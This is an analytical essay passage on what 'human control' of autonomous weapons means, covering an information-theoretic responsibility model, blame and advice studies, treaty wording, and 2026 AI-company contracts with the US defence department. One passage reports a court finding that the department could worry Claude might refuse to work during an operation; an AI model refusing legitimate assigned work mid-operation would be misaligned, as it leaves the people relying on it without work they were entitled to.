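Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose to measure how much a human contributes to what a system does. They use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. For a machine that makes recommendations to a person who has the last word, their formula is:

> human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

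*Z* is the outcome, such as whether the weapon fires, and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about *Z*, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a certain outcome has none. *H(Z|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known. If the recommendation determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the human's share is 0. If it gives no information about the outcome, all the uncertainty remains and the share is 1.

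Suppose a machine recommends firing half the time and holding fire the other half, and an officer follows either recommendation 95 per cent of the time. The weapon then fires in half of all cases, so the outcome carries one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome with 95 per cent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is:

> 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29 bits

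The officer's share is therefore about 0.29, although she overrides the recommendation only 5 per cent of the time. Her share is higher than 5 per cent because the formula gives a lot of weight to surprises, and a rare override is very surprising.

The formula does not measure whether her overrides are correct. Suppose 50 of the machine's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 25 of them recommendations to fire and 25 to hold. The table compares four officers.

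| Officer | Human share | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides exactly the 50 mistakes | 0.29 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 recommendations at random | 0.29 | about 95 |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | about 500 |

The second and third officers have the same share, but one removes every error and the other nearly doubles the number of errors. The coin-tosser has the highest possible share and the worst results. Like the thermostat that switches at random, she affects the outcome without steering it toward a goal. An army that trained officers to raise their share could end up with more wrongful strikes.

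The measure can also miss influence that a person has but does not need to use. If the machine made no mistakes during a mission, an attentive officer would approve every recommendation and have a share of 0, the same as an officer who approved them all without checking. An officer who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would also have a share of 0, because anyone who knew the recommendation could predict her decision.

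Douer and Meyer call the human share "causal responsibility" and present their model as a first step. They do not claim that it measures good judgment. When they apply it to weapons, they assume a rational officer who knows how capable the machine is and uses her information as well as possible, which excludes someone who decides by tossing a coin.

In that application, the officer and the machine each observe a different, imperfect clue to whether an object is a target. If the machine can tell targets from other objects more than twice as well as she can, a rational officer relies on it so heavily that her share falls below 20 per cent. If it is more than three times as good, her share is close to 0. If it is less than a third as good, she decides almost everything. These ratios compare a statistical measure of how well each separates targets from other objects, not percentages of correct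 answers.

The model also suggests that the distinction between in the loop and on the loop can matter less than people think. If time plays no role, an officer in the loop, who must authorise each attack, can have the same share as an officer on the loop, who only has to stop the bad ones, because both use the same information and make the final decision. In a real battle, time often matters, and the attack goes ahead if an officer on the loop runs out of time to stop it.

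These results come from a model, not from observations of soldiers, but they clarify why an inspector cannot tell from an officer's agreement alone whether she is using a machine well or has stopped thinking. If the machine is much better than she is and she has nothing to add, she should rationally agree with it almost always, and automation bias would lead her to do the same. The inspector would have to see what she does when the machine is wrong.

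### Who gets the blame?

Douer and Meyer worry that an officer's formal duties could make her answerable for a strike she did little to determine. A requirement to keep humans in the loop could then expose her to unfair legal liability. There would be someone to hold responsible for each wrongful strike, but it might be the wrong person.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) used a story based on Sparrow's to test how people assign blame. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs enemy soldiers who are surrendering. In one version the pilot is an experienced human, and in the other it is an AI system that can make its own decisions. In an online survey, 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany rated responsibility on a seven-point scale.

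Participants in all three countries held the general more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human one. They also held the AI pilot morally responsible, though less than the human pilot. The average responsibility they assigned to the general and pilot together hardly differed between the AI and human cases.

Sparrow expected people to be reluctant to blame a machine, and he seems to have been wrong about ordinary opinion. His main argument survives because it concerns whom people can fairly blame. If nobody deserves the blame, a public that blames someone anyway makes the problem worse. If the general does deserve it, the risk is that an army could shift some of it onto the machine. In Kneer and Christen's survey, the general who sent the AI pilot received less blame than the human pilot.

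Kneer and Christen's survey provides little evidence about whether human control preserves responsibility. They compared a human pilot with a machine, but did not test whether close supervision of the machine made a difference. They also asked for opinions about an imaginary crime, which cannot show whether anyone would investigate or prosecute a real one.

Supporters of human control also claim that it leaves moral decisions to people. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly people stick to such decisions. In the study, 62 American military cadets worked with a human or robot assistant for three months in a command simulation. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, received the assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again.

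Thirty cadets changed their choice, and cadets were about equally likely to do so whether the adviser was a human or a robot. The adviser then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. There was no correct answer, so none of these changes counts as an error. Tossell and colleagues also didn't include a group that received no advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked again. Still, if the latest advice can change a decision this easily, whoever designs the adviser may strongly influence decisions that formally belong to the officer.

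In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, about 46 per cent of participants agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. The West Point cadets were more sceptical, with slightly more disagreeing than agreeing. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

People can trust a machine and still be unwilling to let it kill without a human decision. Kneer and Christen did not vary the AI pilot's accuracy, so their results do not show whether people would blame the general less, or more, if the AI had a better record than human pilots. A survey could test this by telling different groups that the same weapon has different error rates, then asking separately whether an army may use it and who should answer for its mistakes. If support for using the weapon rose with accuracy but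 blame did not change, people would be treating safety and responsibility as separate reasons for control.

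## Does a minimal definition weaken a rule that requires human control?

A rule that requires human control of weapons can do good only if it stops armies from doing things they would otherwise do. Its strength therefore depends on which uses of weapons it forbids. One version of the rule is stronger than another if it forbids every use the other forbids and some further uses.

Critics can argue that a minimal definition produces the weakest treaty. Suppose a treaty requires every attack by an autonomous weapon to be under human control, and defines control as influence that pushes a result in a direction that fits the controller. The treaty then forbids only attacks that no person influences, or that people influence without giving them any direction. A more demanding definition would keep influence and direction and add other conditions, such as knowledge of the target or the ability to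 call the weapon back, so it would forbid all the same attacks and possibly more.

That treaty would forbid very little beyond cases such as a missile that launches itself because of a fault, or a drone that ignores its settings and flies off at random. Armies usually launch weapons for a purpose, and almost any weapon launched for a purpose meets the minimal definition, provided it more or less works. For example, a commander who sends a drone into a valley to destroy enemy vehicles makes it more likely that the enemy will lose vehicles there, which is what she wants. Article 36 made the same complaint in 2013 about the British minister's promise of "human control".

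### Four cases under three standards

The table applies three standards to the sea mine, the ship's gun, the searching drone and the officer who has a few seconds to approve each target. The minimal standard requires only some directed influence over the attack, however small. The tracking and tracing standard requires that the weapon and its users together respond to the human reasons that matter, and that at least one person understand both the weapon and their own responsibility for it. The individual-attack standard, from Article 36, requires that a person with adequate information start each attack.

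| Case | Minimal | Tracking and tracing | Individual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine | Passes: the navy chose the strait and the signal that triggers the mine | Fails: the mine cannot respond if a ferry produces that signal | Fails: nobody decides to attack a particular ship |
| Ship's gun | Passes: an officer turns it on and an attentive operator can stop it | Probably passes at sea with a well-trained operator, who can correct its mistakes | Depends on whether each missile or the whole salvo counts as one attack |
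| Searching drone | Passes: the commander chose the area, hour and vehicle type | Fails where civilians drive: the drone cannot respond to who is in a lorry | Fails, unless the whole hour counts as one attack |
| Hurried approvals | Passes: no strike happens unless the officer approves it | Probably fails: she has no time to apply her own reasons | Fails: she starts each attack, but with too little information |

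Every case passes the minimal standard, as the critics feared. But whether the officer passes the individual-attack standard depends on whether it requires information as well as a human action for each attack. If it required only the action, she would pass by pressing a button every few seconds. The operator of the ship's gun might fail, although she may understand her situation much better than the officer does.

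Enemark's evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, supports the stricter verdicts on the drone and the officer. He doubts that the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radars, is under meaningful human control, even though it cannot fly beyond a set time or outside set boundaries. People might unexpectedly come close to the target radar, and the Harpy is apparently not designed to switch itself off if they do. On hurried approvals, Enemark thinks control requires enough time to check whether the software has labelled a target correctly. Without that time, people may feel they have no choice but to trust the software.

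A treaty can also be made much stricter without changing the minimal definition, by requiring control over something more specific. Suppose it required control over *which* target a weapon hits. The drone's commander would then fail even the minimal standard, because none of her choices steered the drone to one lorry rather than another of the same type. The navy that laid the mine would fail for the same reason. The officer would still pass, since she can refuse a particular target.

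### How much control a rule demands

A law that requires every car to have a brake allows a car with useless pads, but lawmakers can fix this by requiring a maximum stopping distance, without redefining "brake".

The main reply to the critics is that a rule about human control can also separate the definition of control from the threshold, which is the amount or quality of control the rule requires. A word such as "meaningful" or "appropriate" indicates that there is a threshold. A minimal definition weakens the rule only if the rule sets no threshold, or sets one so vague that any amount of control would meet it.

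A threshold can also separate uses of the same weapon. The commander's drone had a one in a hundred chance of destroying a civilian lorry over the military road at night, and one in five over the market road at noon. She has some control over the risk in both cases, but a treaty could require her, before launching, to set limits that she has good reason to believe keep the risk below one in fifty. She could then send the drone to the military road but not to the market. An officer who launched it without looking at a map would break the rule even if it happened to fly over empty desert, because the risk would be low by luck rather than because of his choices.

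Supporters of a demanding definition can answer that thresholds get dropped as diplomats bargain over each clause. The word "meaningful" has already disappeared from the Geneva drafts. If the definition of "control" itself required knowledge and a fresh decision for each attack, those requirements would remain even without the adjective. This would help, but governments that reject a threshold are unlikely to accept a definition with the same content, because Russia and the United States would notice a strict requirement there too.

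Guarding against a weak reading of "control" matters more outside treaties. When a minister promises that weapons will always be under human control, most listeners probably imagine someone who knows what the weapon is about to hit. Under the minimal definition, the minister can keep the promise with much weaker control. Anyone who uses "control" in the minimal sense therefore has to say at the same time how much control they are promising, and over what.

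### The American and Geneva clauses

The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not use the word "control", so no definition of control would change it. Its strictness depends on the meaning of "appropriate", and the department can revise the directive. Congress requires only that the department report any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Congress could write the directive's requirements into law. This would leave the wording just as loose but prevent the department from changing it by itself.

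The Geneva experts' draft of December 2025 used a similarly flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but followed it with a list of measures. Adding the minimal definition of control to that draft would have done little harm, because an army that sent out a drone with no limit on its area or number of strikes would still have fallen short of those measures.

The 2024 version's prohibition on using autonomous weapons without such control and judgment depended more on its definitions. A government could have accepted the prohibition and kept nearly all its weapons if it understood "control" in the minimal sense and thought that most contexts called for very little of it.

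A minimal definition would most clearly weaken the wording that the experts adopted in September 2026, "control and human judgment". If "human" describes only "judgment", a weapon's own software could supply the control, because even a thermostat has control under a minimal definition. This reading would be much harder to defend if the definition required the controller to understand the situation.

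### The contracts of 2026

The same issues arose in a dispute between the American government and the companies that sell it AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had supplied the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) under a policy that prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

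Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier AI was too unreliable to power them and the necessary guardrails did not exist.

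Neither side's wording sets a threshold for control. "All lawful uses" leaves the threshold to the law, and Anthropic's restriction depends on the human's position in the loop. If someone built Claude into the weapons in the four cases, the restriction would exclude the searching drone but not the software that proposes targets to a hurried officer, because she is still in the loop, however little she knows.

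OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in February 2026 and published part of the text. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department will not use the company's system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause's effect therefore depends on when those other rules require human control.

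This clause applies only where human control is required, so a demanding definition of control would make it weaker. The directive requires human judgment, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not mean manual control or a human in the loop. If "human control" means approving each attack, the directive does not require it, and the clause forbids very little. If "human control" means only influence with direction, the directive arguably requires it for every autonomous weapon, since a person must always decide where and why to use one, and the clause would then apply to all of them.

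The clause has other gaps. The Decoder reports that a critic named Shoker thinks the word "direct" leaves a lot of room, because OpenAI could accept its model as part of an autonomous weapon as long as the model did not make the final decision.

The threshold might also change. OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes could not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from Supreme Court precedent and the published wording that this appears to be incorrect. The published text gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but not in the sentence about human control.

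OpenAI relies on more than this clause. It runs its model only in the cloud with its own safety software, keeps employees with security clearances involved, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. If that is right, keeping the model in the cloud may restrict the army more than the wording of the contract does. Anthropic had no comparable protection. The district court's order describes Anthropic's policy as a purely contractual limit, which the company could not enforce technically or check by monitoring how the department used Claude.

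Google's contract reportedly does contain a threshold. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post quotes it as stating that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". However, The Decoder reports that this wording may only signal that such use is unwelcome, without making it a breach of contract. It also cites Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, who points out that appropriate oversight need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who used the phrase "appropriate human oversight" to describe a consensus between government and industry. Governments and companies can easily agree on "appropriate" oversight if they don't have to define it.

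Anthropic complained of a similar problem in its own talks, saying that the department's proposed compromise came with "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards "at will" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders can check few of these claims because many of the contract documents described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) are heavily redacted.

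After Anthropic refused, the government excluded it from military contracts as a supply chain risk. The California court ruled in August 2026 that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion under a different law. It found that the department could reasonably worry that Claude might refuse to work during an operation (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in Romanian).

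### Holding people responsible

A town might give its residents free library cards and also tax them. If the council broadens its definition of "resident", the library rule becomes more generous because more people can borrow books, but the tax rule becomes more demanding because more people have to pay.

"Control" works in the same way if a treaty uses it both to restrict weapons and to assign responsibility. Suppose the treaty also says that anyone who controlled an unlawful attack is responsible for it. After a drone destroys a bus, its commander might argue that she did not control the attack, because the drone selected the target and nobody could call it back. Under a demanding definition, she may be right. Under the minimal definition, she had some control, because she chose the valley, the hour and the type of vehicle. The planner who recommended the valley and the engineer who decided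 which vehicles the drone would prioritize may have had some too.

A demanding definition can even reward carelessness. Suppose one commander sets tight limits on her drone and another sets none. The second has broken the rule that requires control, but he can also argue more convincingly that he did not control what happened. Supporters of the tracing condition can answer that he is responsible for giving up control, as a drunk driver is. That seems right, but a court would then need a separate rule against launching a weapon without control. Under the minimal definition, it could start from the choices he made.

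A person can have some control over an attack without being guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and someone who made only a small difference to an attack may deserve no blame. Enemark argues that control is meaningful only if it is fair to blame the person who has it. He warns against choosing in advance a scapegoat who could not understand the software or intervene. Under the minimal definition, the hurried officer controlled whether each strike went ahead, and an army could use that fact to make her a scapegoat for mistakes she had no time to catch.

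A rule about responsibility therefore needs a threshold too, but it can be a different one. Lawyers already use different tests of control for different purposes. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Zamani mentions the "effective control" and "overall control" tests, which help decide whether a state is responsible for what a private armed group does. He warns against using them to decide whether an individual is guilty of aiding a crime. Similarly, a treaty could require a great deal of control before anyone launches a weapon, less control before someone has to explain an attack to investigators, and proof of knowledge or intent before a court convicts anyone.

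### Bans in disguise

Wood criticizes some demanding definitions as "bans in disguise". If control requires human action in every attack, no weapon that attacks autonomously can be under human control. A rule requiring human control would then prohibit all autonomous weapons, even though it seems only to set a condition on their use.

Wood objects that such a rule would outlaw weapons that few people want to ban. Anti-missile guns and the systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets often have to fire too quickly for a person to take part. The rule might also outlaw weapons with no autonomy. A munition that scatters several warheads over an area may hit several targets, and if each hit counts as a separate attack, the person who fired it did not decide on each one.

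The history of the phrase gives the charge some support. Zamani points out that Article 36 used the phrase in two ways in its 2013 paper. The group asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, which is a standard for using weapons. It also asked the government not to develop systems that *could* attack without such control, which is a test for deciding which weapons to ban. Many weapons that an army could use under close control could also attack without it.

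But some campaigners openly sought a ban. Wood himself quotes Human Rights Watch, which wrote in 2016 that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could effectively guarantee meaningful control. A government that endorsed that position could hardly claim to have been misled.

Heather Roff, who developed the concept with Richard Moyes, gives a different answer in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. She says they meant control through processes and rules, not physical control of a weapon. Moyes focused on individual attacks to limit weapons in time and space, for example by confining them to a marked area. Roff imagines a combat aircraft that, on its own, flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses a munition, fires it and flies home. She thinks meaningful human control could permit it.

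Roff answers Wood's charge, but her answer again raises the worry that a minimal definition weakens the requirement. If that aircraft can be under meaningful human control, the phrase may exclude very little unless the processes and rules are strict, and she does not list them in detail.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "attack". Wood notes that in law an attack can be a larger concerted effort rather than a single strike. This weakens his own objection, because an officer who switches on a ship's gun against a salvo of missiles could then be deciding on one attack. But this wider meaning also makes it easier to count the drone's whole hour of searching as one attack. Campaigners who rely on the word alone cannot forbid the drone without also forbidding the gun.

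They can avoid this choice by giving a reason to treat the two weapons differently. The gun defends a ship against objects in a predictable setting, while the drone searches for vehicles that may have people in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme makes such an exception, and the US directive exempts some defensive systems from its senior review. But governments may not accept the distinction. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote to Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive", according to The Next Web (2026). His point has some basis, since the same interceptor can protect a field hospital or an invading army. A treaty would have to define the exception by what the weapon fires at and where, because armies can describe almost anything as defence.

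A ban may still be the right policy, but writing it into the definition skips the argument for it. People who think limits set before launch can give a commander enough control deserve to be told what those limits fail to prevent, rather than have their view excluded by definition.

### Agreement on a vague phrase

Diplomats had a reason to leave the threshold vague, although doing so looks like a mistake if so much depends on it. Roff recalls that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept", designed to get governments to discuss a binding prohibition. It succeeded by that measure, because governments spent years discussing control even though they could not agree on what autonomy was. Roff also argued in a 2016 briefing that the American phrase about human judgment amounts to the same thing as meaningful human control.

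Holland Michel (2026) thinks the drawbacks of a minimal definition have outweighed its benefits. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an April article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he calls "meaningful" the weak point of the whole debate. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer can provide part of the control by writing targeting code years before a battle. He thinks the word has lost meaning as governments have argued over it.

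He also finds the word "meaningful" too passive. Governments have mostly discussed what must be in place, such as a chain of command and a way to intervene, but an army could have all of this without anyone paying attention. He proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, undistracted and aware of their own biases, rather than having "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". For example, a weapon's interface might require the user to confirm from another source that no civilians are near a target before approving the attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had trusted the AI uncritically or blindly dismissed it.

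That interface would help the hurried officer, who needs information from outside the software. It is less clear that the new word would settle the diplomats' argument. Holland Michel accepts "human" and "control", so he is proposing a different threshold, and "mindful" is also open to interpretation. A commander might think carefully for a whole morning before sending a drone into a valley where nobody can call it back. A ship's crew has only seconds to fire a gun at an incoming missile, yet he writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. If the standard covers only the user's state of mind, it could allow the commander to send the drone but forbid the crew from firing the gun.

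The vagueness of "meaningful" is also not the main reason the talks have moved slowly. The drafts replaced the word well before the review conference of November 2026, and Russia, the United States and Israel still opposed binding rules there. Holland Michel himself accepts that the failings of multilateral diplomacy also slowed the talks. A clearer phrase would not have removed the disagreement, though it might have exposed it sooner.

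In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a compromise that would keep "meaningful human control" partly vague but set a minimum standard. Wood cites her discussion of two kinds of minimum, one being a minimum meaning for the phrase and the other being the phrase itself as the minimum that regulation must demand. Crootof's own minimum is existing humanitarian law. Governments could still disagree about what the phrase adds to that law, but they could not interpret it in a way that reduced the protection civilians already have.

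Crootof's proposed floor would matter in a case that worries Roff. Suppose an army can attack a tank near a village with either an unguided mortar, which a soldier aims and fires, or a more accurate autonomous weapon. Someone who cares only about whether a human aims and fires the weapon would choose the mortar, even if it is likely to kill more villagers. Under Crootof's proposal, nobody could cite human control as a reason to drop the precautions the law requires.

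The minimal definition could set a minimum meaning for "control", but all four weapons in the table already meet it, so a treaty needs a stricter minimum. One candidate is the rule in the December 2025 draft against using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. That rule would probably prohibit a mine that stays active for months in a busy strait, and allow a drone that searches for an hour over trenches that civilians left long ago. However, governments may treat the minimum as all they have to do. A state that wanted stricter control could impose it on its own forces, but could not use the treaty to demand it from its neighbours.
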